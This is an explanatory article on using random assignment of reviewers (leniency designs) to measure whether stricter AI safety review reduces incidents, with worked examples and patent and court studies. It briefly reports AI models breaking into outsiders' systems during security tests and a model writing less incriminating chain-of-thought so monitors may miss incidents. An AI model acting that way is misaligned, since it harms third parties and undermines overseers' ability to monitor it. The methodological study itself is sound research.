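# Using random assignment of reviewers to measure whether stricter AI safety review works

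## Why comparing strictly and leniently reviewed AI systems misleads

In AI safety review, a reviewer checks an AI system, or a product, user or action that involves one, and can impose something as a result. The reviewer may be a person, an organisation or another AI model. Audits are a form of review, and so is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its failures. Economists call whatever the reviewer imposes or withholds the *treatment*, as in a drug trial. For an AI system, the treatment might be a required fix, an extra round of testing or a rejection. A reviewer's *strictness* is the share of comparable cases in which that reviewer imposes the treatment, and leniency is the share in which the reviewer withholds it.

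The best-known reviews are those that AI laboratories carry out before releasing a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the outcome for one model, GPT-6 Astra. The company judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

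Outside audits are younger and less settled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define them as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, plus evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Actual access varies a lot. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal risk report of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Two weeks later, their employer, the evaluation group METR, had far more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed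 an early warning threshold. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Organisations also vet AI products they buy from others. For example, departments in a hospital network might want to use several hundred AI tools from vendors each year. A handful of staff reviewers would each take the next file from the pile and approve it, send it back for more testing or turn it down. This invented example will be useful below because it has many similar cases and several people deciding them.

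In all three settings someone has to choose how strict to be, and strictness has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. So it matters both whether stricter review lowers the number of later *incidents* and by how much. An incident is a recorded harm or safety failure that involves a reviewed system within a stated period after the review.

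### Riskier systems draw more scrutiny

Comparing heavily reviewed AI systems with lightly reviewed ones is a misleading test of whether stricter review works, because reviewers don't choose which systems to scrutinize more at random. Astra got a delay and extra safeguards because OpenAI thought it was more dangerous than any model it had released before.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this comparison can be. Suppose there are 1,000 high-risk AI products and 1,000 low-risk ones. Without extra testing, 20% of the high-risk products and 2% of the low-risk ones would have an incident within a year. Extra testing halves both rates. Reviewers reasonably require it for 900 of the high-risk products and only 100 of the low-risk ones.

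| | Extra testing | No extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk products | 90 incidents among 900 (10%) | 20 incidents among 100 (20%) |
| Low-risk products | 1 incident among 100 (1%) | 18 incidents among 900 (2%) |
| All products | 91 incidents among 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 incidents among 1,000 (3.8%) |

Extra testing halves the rate of incidents for every kind of product, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it more than doubles the rate. Statisticians call this confounding. Riskier products get more testing and also have more incidents, so the plain comparison mixes the effect of testing with the effect of risk.

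Comparing high-risk products only with other high-risk products solves the problem in the table, because its rows separate products by risk. A real researcher has only what the file records about risk, while the reviewer also watched the demonstration and heard the vendor dodge a question. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, include this in their model of a bail judge, who uses whatever information is available to estimate how likely the defendant is to misbehave before trial and detains the defendant if the estimate passes some threshold. Any of that information missing from the data will still distort the comparison, however many recorded traits the researcher adjusts for.

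The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, discuss startups that apply for patents. Startups with better scientists and bigger research budgets submit stronger applications and so win more patents, but they would also have gone on to invent more without them. Comparing startups that win patents with those that don't therefore makes patents look more valuable than they are. Strict AI audits could likewise look more effective than they are if the most careful developers volunteered for the toughest auditors. Without knowing which developers sought or attracted strict review, we can't tell whether a plain comparison overstates or understates its benefits.

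### Before and after

Another approach compares a single developer's incident counts before and after its review became stricter. This removes any fixed differences between developers, but it can't separate the effect of stricter review from the effects of the many other changes that usually occur in AI over the same period.

Suppose OpenAI had fewer incidents in the months after Astra's release on 3 September 2026 than in the months before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists what changed on that date. Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which should increase incidents. It was also better aligned, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, which should reduce them. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, so it would now catch incidents it had previously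 missed. But Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, so monitors may now miss other incidents. Comparing incident totals from before and after the release can't separate the effect of stricter review from the effects of these other changes.

A review can itself change how many incidents are recorded. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Preparing for the outside review added this incident to the count, although the review did not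 cause it.

### Preventable in hindsight

Instead of comparing groups, one could examine known incidents individually and ask whether something could have stopped each one. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* for 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They asked whether safeguards around the model while it runs, such as permission gates, output filters and sandboxes (sealed-off environments), could have blocked or contained each failure. They coded 40 incidents as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's CICERO system, mainly to the system's internal goals.

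The survey's figure of 40 out of 52 incidents, or 77%, is not an estimate of the share that stricter review would prevent. The coding concerns runtime safeguards, and a reviewer might not think to require the right one. The coders knew how each incident ended and could look for a safeguard to fit it, whereas a reviewer has to choose before anything has gone wrong. The collection also leaves out all the systems that had no incidents, with or without safeguards, so it can't be used to compare incident rates. Ng and colleagues themselves offer the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern "rather than causal proof for every individual incident".

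OpenAI made a judgement of the same type after its agents compromised a third party's systems during a security evaluation. The company ran tests and concluded that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the compromise. The tests make this judgement better grounded than one based on coding incidents without testing, but it concerns a single event and doesn't show how many incidents a stricter reviewer would prevent across the next hundred systems.

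### Letting chance pick the reviewer

Statisticians say that every system has two *potential outcomes*: what would happen after the review if the reviewer imposed the treatment, and what would happen if the reviewer did not. The effect of the treatment on that system is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because a product either went through the extra testing or it didn't, so all these comparisons lack one outcome for every system. The best anyone can do is use another group's outcomes in place of the missing ones, and the low-risk products in the table were a poor substitute for the high-risk ones.

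Random assignment creates a good comparison group. If a coin flip decides which products get extra testing, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including the risks that nobody wrote down. Medical researchers settle such questions this way. But a laboratory is unlikely to toss a coin over whether a model like Astra gets stronger safeguards, and the public is even less likely to approve.

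Assigning reviewers at random is much easier to accept, and many institutions already do something close to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that some assign cases at random for fairness, while in others the rotation of shifts happens to produce nearly the same result. In their simplest example, a coin flip sends each patent application to one of two examiners, one strict and one lenient.

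Suppose that one reviewer in the hospital network requires extra testing for 60 of every 100 files and another requires it for 40. The network assigns files at random, so the two reviewers' files are equally risky on average. If the stricter reviewer would require testing for every file that the more lenient one would, then 40 of every 100 files would be tested under either reviewer and 40 under neither. The other 20, called the *marginal cases*, would be tested only if the stricter reviewer got them. If the reviewers also differ in no other way that affects safety, any difference between their incident rates, beyond chance, must come from the marginal cases. Dividing that difference by 0.2, the marginal cases' share of all files, gives the average effect of extra testing on those cases.

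Economists call the random assignment of reviewers an *instrument*, meaning something random that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through that change. A study that uses it is called a *leniency design*, also known as a judge or examiner design. It provides some of the evidence a randomised trial would, even though reviewers decide each case on its merits.

### How much reviewers differ

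Random assignment helps only if reviewers decide differently from one another, and they do. Chyn and colleagues begin with a 1932 study of New Jersey courts, where defendants were assigned to judges at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. The same study reported that more than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam paper and gave it marks ranging from 28 to 92.

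In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment and a repeat in 2021. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, where chance at the same acceptance rate would have given 35%. Both results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had randomly assigned reviewers again. Agreement was worse on whether a paper needed an ethics check, which is the question closest to safety review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

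The conference figures show something a little different from the court figures. In 2021 the two sets of committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, so overall they were about equally strict. This is expected, because the organisers drew a new pair of committees for each paper, so differences between tough and soft reviewers averaged out. The experiment shows that decisions were inconsistent, but a leniency design needs reviewers who are consistently stricter than their colleagues, as the New Jersey judges seem to have been. The conference does illustrate marginal cases well. When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

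For decades, the disparity between judges was mainly a complaint about fairness. In 1995 Waldfogel used it to study which cases go to trial. Chyn and colleagues single out Jeffrey Kling's 2006 study as pioneering. It used differences between sentencing judges to estimate how the length of a prison term affects earnings after release. The approach has since spread to at least 136 studies, on topics such as pre-trial detention, bankruptcy, foster care, disability benefits, patents and medical diagnosis. No published study appears to have applied it to AI safety review, so the evidence that it works comes from these other fields.

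The method gives a trustworthy answer only if four conditions hold. Assignment must be random, at least among cases of the same type that arrive in the same period, so that no reviewer gets riskier cases than another. Reviewers must differ in strictness enough to change what happens to a fair number of cases. The reviewer must affect later incidents only through the treatment under study, which economists call *exclusion*. And a stricter reviewer must impose the treatment on every case where a more lenient one would (*monotonicity*).

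## How the effect is calculated from reviewers' differing strictness

In an invented example, a directory lists AI agents that book travel, answer customers or write code on a user's behalf. Before the directory lists a new product, a reviewer examines it and may require a safety fix, such as making the agent ask the user to confirm each payment. The directory has two reviewers, one strict and one lenient. A computer randomly assigns each product to one of them, and each reviewer ends up with 1,000 products.

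The strict reviewer requires a fix for 60% of products and the lenient reviewer for 40%. Within a year, 5% of the strict reviewer's products have an incident, compared with 6% of the lenient reviewer's. The effect of a required fix is then

(5% − 6%) / (60% − 40%) = −5 percentage points

The top of this fraction, a fall of one percentage point, is the *assignment effect*: the difference in outcomes between products that went to different reviewers, whatever caused it. Economists also call it the reduced form. As in the hospital example, dividing it by the difference in strictness gives the average effect on the marginal cases. In counts, the strict reviewer required 200 more fixes and had 10 fewer incidents, or one incident avoided for every 20 extra fixes. (The example treats the rates as exact. In real data, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten incidents.)

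### Inside the example

Calculating the ratio requires only the totals, but splitting the products into three groups shows why it works. Suppose 40% of products are so worrying that both reviewers would require a fix, and 10% of these have an incident even with the fix. Another 40% look safe enough that neither reviewer would require a fix, and 2% of these have an incident. The remaining 20% are marginal cases, where only the strict reviewer would require a fix. Of these, 6% have an incident without the fix and 1% with it.

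| Type of product | Strict reviewer's 1,000 | Lenient reviewer's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always fixed | 400 fixed, 40 incidents | 400 fixed, 40 incidents |
| Never fixed | 400 unfixed, 8 incidents | 400 unfixed, 8 incidents |
| Marginal | 200 fixed, 2 incidents | 200 unfixed, 12 incidents |
| All | 600 fixed, 50 incidents | 400 fixed, 60 incidents |

The always-fixed and never-fixed products contribute 48 incidents to each reviewer's total, so they cancel out when the researcher subtracts one total from the other. The remaining difference of ten incidents comes entirely from the marginal cases.

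Comparing fixed products with unfixed ones, without regard to who reviewed them, would make fixes appear to increase the risk of an incident, when they actually lower it by 5 percentage points for the products whose treatment depends on the reviewer. The 1,000 fixed products had 82 incidents (40 + 2 + 40), or 8.2%, and the 1,000 unfixed ones had 28 (8 + 8 + 12), or 2.8%, a difference of 5.4 points. This comparison is confounded because 800 of the fixed products are of the type that worried both reviewers.

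In real data, nobody can tell which individual products are marginal, because a product that the strict reviewer fixed might be one that the lenient reviewer would have fixed too. But the researcher can still calculate the marginal group's average incident rates by subtraction. Every product that the lenient reviewer fixed is of the always-fixed type, so that type's incident rate is 40 in 400, or 10%. The strict reviewer's 600 fixed products should include another 400 of this type, with about 40 incidents. That leaves 2 incidents among 200 marginal products, or 1%. The same subtraction for unfixed products gives 12 in 200, or 6%.

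The data don't show what fixes do for the other 80% of products. A fix might have cut the always-fixed products' incident rate from 30% to 10%, or it might have done nothing. The totals would be the same either way, because no reviewer left any of those products unfixed. The subtraction also relies on monotonicity, so it fails if each reviewer would have some products fixed that the other would leave unfixed.

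### More than two reviewers

With many reviewers, a researcher could plot each one as a point, with strictness on the horizontal axis and the incident rate on the vertical axis. If fixes work, the points should slope downwards. The general formula gives the slope:

effect = Cov(Y, p) / Cov(D, p)

Here Y is 1 if a product has an incident within the year and 0 if it doesn't, D is 1 if the reviewer required a fix and 0 if not, and p is the strictness of the reviewer assigned to the product. "Cov" stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the two-reviewer example, Cov(Y, p) is −0.0005 and Cov(D, p) is 0.01, so the ratio is −0.05, or −5 percentage points, as before.

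The plain comparison is calculated as Cov(Y, D) / Cov(D, D), which in the example is 0.0135 / 0.25, or +5.4 points. This is the leniency design's formula with the decision about each product in place of the reviewer's general tendency. A product's own risk influences the decision about it, but random assignment prevents that risk from affecting which reviewer the product gets.

With more than two reviewers, the formula gives the same result as calculating the simple ratio for every pair of reviewers and taking a weighted average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that each pair's weight depends on the square of the difference in strictness. Suppose three reviewers with equal caseloads require fixes for 30%, 50% and 60% of products. The pair 30 points apart gets 64% of the weight, the pair 20 points apart gets 29%, and the pair 10 points apart gets 7%. The estimate therefore mostly reflects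 products on which the most and least strict reviewers would disagree.

### Comparing reviewers in the same queue

Few institutions draw from a single pool of reviewers. Suppose the directory has one queue for agents that can spend money and another for agents that only answer questions, and randomly assigns products to reviewers within each queue. In the payments queue, reviewers require fixes for 70% of products, and 10% of products have incidents. In the question-answering queue, the figures are 30% and 2%. A researcher who merged the queues and compared their averages would estimate that requiring a fix raises the incident rate by (10% − 2%) / (70% − 30%), or 20 percentage points. This estimate is again confounded, because the two queues handle different kinds of products.

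The researcher therefore compares each reviewer with colleagues who could have received the same product. A payments reviewer who requires fixes for 75% of products, when the queue's average is 70%, is 5 percentage points stricter than average. A question-answering reviewer who requires fixes for 45%, when that queue's average is 30%, is 15 points stricter than average and so counts as the stricter of the two. To do this, the researcher adds a control variable for each queue, which subtracts the queue's average from every other variable.

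The controls should usually include time as well. A reviewer who left the directory in March saw an earlier generation of AI models than one who started in June, so the researcher needs a separate control for each queue in each period. Similarly, Chyn and colleagues would control for the weekend in a bail court where one group of judges rotates through weekend shifts and another through weekday shifts. They warn against controlling for anything that the review itself could have changed. In the directory, the researcher therefore shouldn't control for how many tests a developer ran after hearing from the reviewer, since extra testing may be one way a required fix prevents incidents.

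### Checking that assignment was random

If assignment was random within queues, strict and lenient reviewers should have received similar products. Researchers test this with a *balance check*, which compares facts recorded about the two groups' products before the review.

The most useful version of the check applies the formula used for incidents to a fact fixed before the review. Suppose that 31% of the strict reviewer's products can make payments and 29% of the lenient reviewer's can. The ratio is (31% − 29%) / (60% − 40%), or +10 points. Taken literally, this means that requiring a fix makes a product 10 points more likely to have been built for payments, which is impossible because the developer built it before the review. The figure instead measures the imbalance between the two reviewers' products, on the same scale as the effect. If payment agents have incidents 10 points more often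 than other agents, this imbalance would add about 1 point to the estimate, changing it from −5 to −4.

Chance could easily produce a gap of two points between piles of 1,000 products, so the gap wouldn't be evidence of tampering with the assignment. Several such gaps in the same direction would be more worrying. Chyn and colleagues distinguish two tests. Comparing products' traits with reviewers' strictness is better at detecting the imbalance that would bias the estimate. Comparing traits across individual reviewers can also catch other departures from random assignment, such as one reviewer getting all the coding agents. Neither test can detect an imbalance in a trait that nobody recorded.

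### Why small caseloads bring the bias back

The covariance formula uses each reviewer's true strictness, p, which is the share of products the reviewer would require fixes for over an endless run of comparable products. A researcher has to estimate p from the decisions in the data, and the standard method is *two-stage least squares*. The researcher first calculates each reviewer's fix rate, then puts that rate into the formula in place of p.

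This works well when each reviewer has decided 1,000 cases, but not when each has decided 20. Suppose a reviewer with 20 products happens to get three more of the dangerous ones than their colleagues did. Requiring fixes for those three raises the reviewer's fix rate by 15 points, so they look strict when they were only unlucky. The same three products are also more likely to have incidents. Across all reviewers, high fix rates will therefore tend to go with high incident rates, for the same reason as in the plain comparison.

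The problem is worst when each reviewer handles only one product. Each reviewer's fix rate is then 0% or 100%, depending on the decision about that product, so it equals D and the formula becomes exactly the plain comparison.

We can calculate the size of the drift for the directory. Suppose it now has many reviewers and the same mix of products as before. Half the reviewers would require fixes for 60% of products, and the other half for 40%. The true effect is still −5 points.

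| Products per reviewer | Expected first-stage F | Typical two-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.7 | −4.7 points |
| 216 | 10.0 | −3.9 points |
| 100 | 5.2 | −2.9 points |
| 40 | 2.7 | −0.9 points |
| 20 | 1.8 | +0.9 points |

With 20 products per reviewer, the estimate has the wrong sign. At that number, more than half of the apparent variation in strictness between reviewers comes from which products they happened to draw. Adding more reviewers with 20 products each wouldn't help, because the bias depends on the number of products per reviewer.

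The *first-stage F statistic* in the middle column compares how much reviewers' fix rates vary with how much they would vary by chance if all the reviewers were equally strict. A value near 1 means that the reviewers differ no more than chance would predict. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb that connects it to the bias:

bias of two-stage estimate ≈ bias of plain comparison / ((1 − R²) × expected F)

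R² is the share of the variation in decisions that the reviewers' identities explain. It is usually close to zero and is 0.04 here. The rule assumes that the unexplained part of the outcomes and decisions is equally variable for all cases. In the example, the plain comparison is off by 10.4 points (+5.4 instead of −5). With 20 products per reviewer, the rule gives a bias of 10.4 / (0.96 × 1.83), or about 5.9 points, which moves the estimate from −5 to +0.9.

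This is also one reason economists conventionally want F to be above 10. Below that, two-stage least squares keeps more than about a tenth of the bias the researcher was trying to remove. The directory would need 216 products per reviewer to reach an F of 10.

### Leaving out the case's own decision

The problem comes from using a product's own decision to estimate how strict its reviewer is, so the researcher leaves that decision out and calculates the fix rate from the reviewer's other products. If a reviewer required fixes for 10 of 20 products, the rate is 9 out of 19 for a product that needed a fix and 10 out of 19 for one that didn't. Whether a product was dangerous then no longer affects the fix rate used for it. In the directory with 20 products per reviewer, this centres the formula's estimates on −5 points again.

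Statisticians call this leave-one-out approach a jackknife. More than 90% of the leniency designs that Chyn and colleagues surveyed use some version of it, but a simple version can be biased when there are controls for queues. Suppose the researcher calculates a reviewer's rate without the product in question, then subtracts the queue's average with the product still included. A required fix for that product raises the queue's average slightly, which makes the reviewer look more lenient by comparison. The resulting bias usually runs in the opposite direction to that of two-stage least squares. It is negligible when there are far fewer controls than reviewers, but it can be just as large when the researcher needs a control for every queue in every month.

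Michal Kolesár's 2013 *unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator* (UJIVE) deals with this by leaving the product's own decision out of both parts of the calculation. Chyn et al. and Goldsmith-Pinkham et al. both recommend it as the default. Its results stay roughly unbiased even when F is low, if there are enough reviewers for their small differences to add up to a clear signal.

Running UJIVE and then keeping the result only if F is above 10 would be a mistake. Chyn and colleagues simulated 100 judges with 100 cases each and varied how much the judges differed. With a jackknife estimator, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true effect no more than the expected 5% of the time, even when the judges barely differed. When the researchers discarded the simulated datasets with an F below 10, the remaining intervals missed the true effect nearly half the time. A likely reason is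 that when judges are almost identical, datasets pass only when chance makes the judges look different. Chyn and colleagues suggest a much weaker filter, checking that cases sent to apparently stricter judges do get the treatment more often.

### When products arrive in batches

A *standard error* measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. The usual formula assumes that the institution assigned each case separately. If the directory's computer draws a reviewer separately for each product, this assumption holds and the researcher needs no adjustment, even if products from the same developer tend to fail together.

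Suppose instead that whoever is on duty reviews every product that arrives that day. If 2,000 products arrive over 40 days, there are 40 random assignments rather than 2,000. The researcher should then *cluster* the standard errors by day, which means treating each day's products as a single draw. Many published studies cluster by reviewer, often to be cautious. Both guides advise against this because the right level of clustering depends on how the institution assigned the cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that nobody has yet formally extended the argument to designs with many reviewers, though they think the rule is a natural one to follow.

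Batches also undermine the leave-one-out remedy. If a developer submits eight agents on the same day, all built on one flawed model, the reviewer on duty may require fixes for all eight. Leaving out one product's decision still leaves seven that reflect the same flaw, so the reviewer's apparent strictness still depends on the product's own risk. To avoid this, the researcher has to leave out all of that day's decisions.

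The choice of which cases to leave out made a large difference when Chyn and colleagues studied how release before trial affected conviction in 91,282 criminal cases from weekend bail hearings in Miami-Dade County. One judge handled all the cases of a given type on a given date, and defendants arrested on the same day may resemble one another because of where the police were working. In an ordinary regression, release appeared to lower the chance of conviction by 23 percentage points. The estimate was 27 points with two-stage least squares, 29 with UJIVE leaving out only the defendant's own case, and 43 with UJIVE leaving out the whole shift. The estimates move further from the ordinary regression result as each source of contamination is removed, as the theory predicts. But the 95% confidence interval for the last estimate runs from 3 to 83 points, so chance could account for much of the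 movement.

### A test on 32,514 patent applications

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied the whole procedure to US patent office data by re-analysing a study of what a startup gains from its first patent. That study, *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020), found that startups that happened to draw lenient examiners had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. The re-analysis looked at whether startups went on to invent more. It covers 32,514 first-time applications that startups filed after 2001 and the office decided by 2013. The office approved 65% of them. Approval is the treatment here, so lenient examiners give it more often, whereas in the agent directory strict reviewers do.

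The patent office sends each application to an "art unit", a team of examiners who specialise in one technology. Examiners differ in leniency partly because more experienced ones grant more patents, as Lemley and Sampat (2012) found in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*. The evidence that assignment within a unit is close to random comes largely from interviews in the same paper. Many units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give the next application to the next free examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore controlled for each art unit in each year and treated every application as a separate draw, with no clustering.

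Of the eight characteristics checked for balance, seven showed no statistically significant imbalance at the 5% level. The exception was the share of applications in chemistry and related fields, which was imbalanced by 4 percentage points. There was no sign that better-funded startups drew more lenient examiners.

The checks for imbalance are weakest on the best available measure of an application's quality, which is whether the European or Japanese patent office approved the same invention. Only 3,287 of the startups' applications had a European decision, and only 1,206 had a Japanese one. The European estimate is only 1 percentage point, but its standard error is 21 points, so the check could have missed an imbalance larger than the effects that the study reports.

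There is also direct evidence against random assignment. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, used 2.7 million applications to test whether examiners in the same art unit and year received the same mix of technologies. About a quarter of their tests rejected random assignment at the 1% level, when only about 1% would do so by chance. Specialisation was weaker in computing than in chemistry or biotechnology. Examiners who were one standard deviation more specialised also approved about 3 percentage points fewer applications. An examiner's strictness may therefore partly reflect the type of technology they review, which could itself affect a startup's later inventions.

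Righi and Simcoe found little sign that supervisors steer the most valuable or broadest applications to particular examiners, and differences in technology explained much of the other sorting they detected. This is consistent with the re-analysis, where the only significant imbalance was also in technology. The assignment of patent examiners therefore seems reasonably close to random within narrow fields, but it is not fully random like the assignment of reviewers in the hypothetical agent directory. A real directory could avoid disputes about whether assignment was random by having a computer draw the reviewers and keeping a record of each draw.

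The table gives the estimated effect of approval on three later outcomes, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Later outcome | Ordinary regression | Two-stage, current examiners' rates | Two-stage, examiners' past rates | UJIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup applies for another patent | 23.4 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Startup wins another patent | 22.3 (0.5) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 25.9 (5.0) |
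| Other patents cite its later ones | 16.4 (0.5) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 18.3 (4.9) |

All four methods give estimates in which winning a first patent leads to more invention. The effects are large, given that only 40% of startups in the sample applied again at all. The two-stage estimates based on current rates lie between the ordinary regression and UJIVE estimates for all three outcomes, as expected if small caseloads bias them towards the ordinary regression, which is itself biased. The same is true for two of the three outcomes that count applications, approvals and citations.

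The column based on past rates uses the original study's measure of leniency, which comes from each examiner's earlier decisions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the column's higher estimates may come from the bias that arises when a leave-out measure is used with many controls. That explanation fits imperfectly, because the bias normally pushes estimates away from the ordinary regression estimate and beyond the UJIVE estimate, and only the citation estimate follows that pattern.

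The differences between the estimates are small compared with the uncertainty in the UJIVE column. For a startup's chance of applying again, UJIVE gives a 95% range of about 7 to 28 percentage points, which includes the ordinary regression result. These data therefore don't prove that the simpler methods got the size of the effect wrong, but they do show that two-stage least squares understates the uncertainty. Its standard errors in the current-rates column are about a third of UJIVE's because it counts chance differences in examiners' caseloads as real differences in leniency, which overstates the random variation available for estimating the effect. A researcher using it would have reported that a first patent raises the chance of another application by 20 to 26 points.

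## When strict reviewers are not stricter about everything

The calculation for the agent directory relied on monotonicity, which means that the strict reviewer would require a fix for every product where the lenient reviewer would have required one. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced this condition in 1994, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the same paper already noted how demanding it is when officials decide who gets a treatment. In his 2021 Nobel lecture, Imbens still called it "not so plausible" for judge designs. Mungan's *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) opens with that remark.

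### One ranking, different cut-offs

Suppose each reviewer estimates the probability that a product is dangerous and requires a fix if the estimate reaches some cut-off. In the model that Chyn and colleagues use for bail judges, the cut-off depends on how much the decision-maker minds each kind of mistake:

cut-off = b / (a + b + c)

Here a is how much the reviewer minds passing a dangerous product, b is how much they mind requiring a needless fix, and c is how much they value requiring a fix for a dangerous product. If we set c to zero for simplicity, a reviewer who minds a missed danger nine times as much as a needless fix has a cut-off of 10%, and one who minds it four times as much has a cut-off of 20%.

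If both reviewers would make the same estimate for every product, they disagree only about products they estimate at between 10% and 20%. The first reviewer is always stricter about those, so monotonicity holds. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Vytlacil, which implies that monotonicity is equivalent to assuming that all reviewers rank cases in the same order and differ only in their thresholds.

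Economists call a product a *complier* if only the strict reviewer would fix it, and a *defier* if only the lenient reviewer would. Under monotonicity there are no defiers, so every marginal case is a complier. Imbens and Angrist proved that the ratio from the previous section then equals the average effect on compliers, which they named the *local average treatment effect*. A trial that assigned fixes by coin flip would instead give the average effect on all products, including those on which the reviewers agree.

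Defiers matter because fixes in safety review normally help some products more than others. If a fix had the same effect on every product, the ratio would equal that effect whichever products were the marginal cases.

### When reviewers worry about different hazards

*Tolerating defiance?* (de Chaisemartin, 2017) gives an example from the courts. Judge A considers only the severity of the offence, while judge B is softer on poor defendants and harder on rich ones. If most defendants are poor, B is more lenient than A overall but stricter with rich defendants.

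Something similar could easily happen in the agent directory. Suppose the strict reviewer is a privacy lawyer who usually requires a fix when an agent stores personal data. The lenient reviewer used to work in computer security and requires a fix mainly when an agent could help someone break into a network. Many agents store personal data and few could help with a break-in, so the lawyer requires more fixes. But the lawyer also passes some agents that the security specialist would not.

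Decision-makers who are equally strict overall can disagree about many cases. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied Canadian judges who decide refugee appeals, and estimated that judges with equal approval rates would disagree about the right outcome for 13% of claimants. If these judges all ranked claimants the same way, they would never disagree. The ethics checks at the 2021 NeurIPS conference were even further from a common ranking. Of the 42 papers flagged, one set of committees alone flagged 20 and the other alone flagged 19, so compliers barely outnumbered defiers. Each set contained many different people, so this partly reflects noise rather than settled priorities.

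Defiers can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose the lawyer alone would fix 30% of the directory's products and the security specialist alone would fix 10%. Each of the lawyer's fixes lowers the chance of an incident by 1 percentage point. Each of the specialist's fixes lowers it by 5 points, because it deals with a more serious danger.

| Type of product | Number in each reviewer's 1,000 | Incidents the lawyer prevents | Incidents the specialist prevents |
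|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lawyer would fix (compliers) | 300 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the specialist would fix (defiers) | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Both or neither would fix | 600 | Same for both | Same for both |

The lawyer requires 200 more fixes per 1,000 products and ends up with 2 more incidents. The general formula, which de Chaisemartin takes from earlier work by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, subtracts the defiers instead of adding them:

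estimate = (share of compliers × effect on compliers − share of defiers × effect on defiers) / (share of compliers − share of defiers)

With the numbers above, the estimate is (−0.3 + 0.5) / (0.3 − 0.1), or +1 percentage point. A researcher would conclude that fixes cause incidents, even though every fix in the example helps.

The size of the error depends on how many defiers there are and how differently they respond. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) proposes varying both quantities. If the specialist's fixes also lowered risk by 1 point, the estimate would be −1, which is correct. If they lowered it by 2 points, the estimate would be −0.5, and at 3 points it would be zero. If they had no effect, the estimate would be −1.5, which exaggerates the benefit of the lawyer's fixes. The researcher can't get either quantity from the records, which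 show only that one reviewer's rate of requiring fixes was 20 percentage points higher than the other's.

### When reviewers differ in skill

Reviewers who care about the same hazards can still rank products differently if some are better at spotting danger. The best evidence comes from radiologists, who decide from chest X-rays whether a patient has pneumonia. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where two of the three work, says the study covered more than 4 million potential cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

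The radiologists seem to regard missing a case of pneumonia as worse than diagnosing one that isn't there, so those who are less able to tell sick patients from healthy ones diagnose more patients. Mungan notes that in these data the radiologists who gave more false diagnoses also missed more real cases. If all the radiologists ranked patients the same way, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer sick ones. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring skill can make studies based on assigned decision-makers highly misleading.

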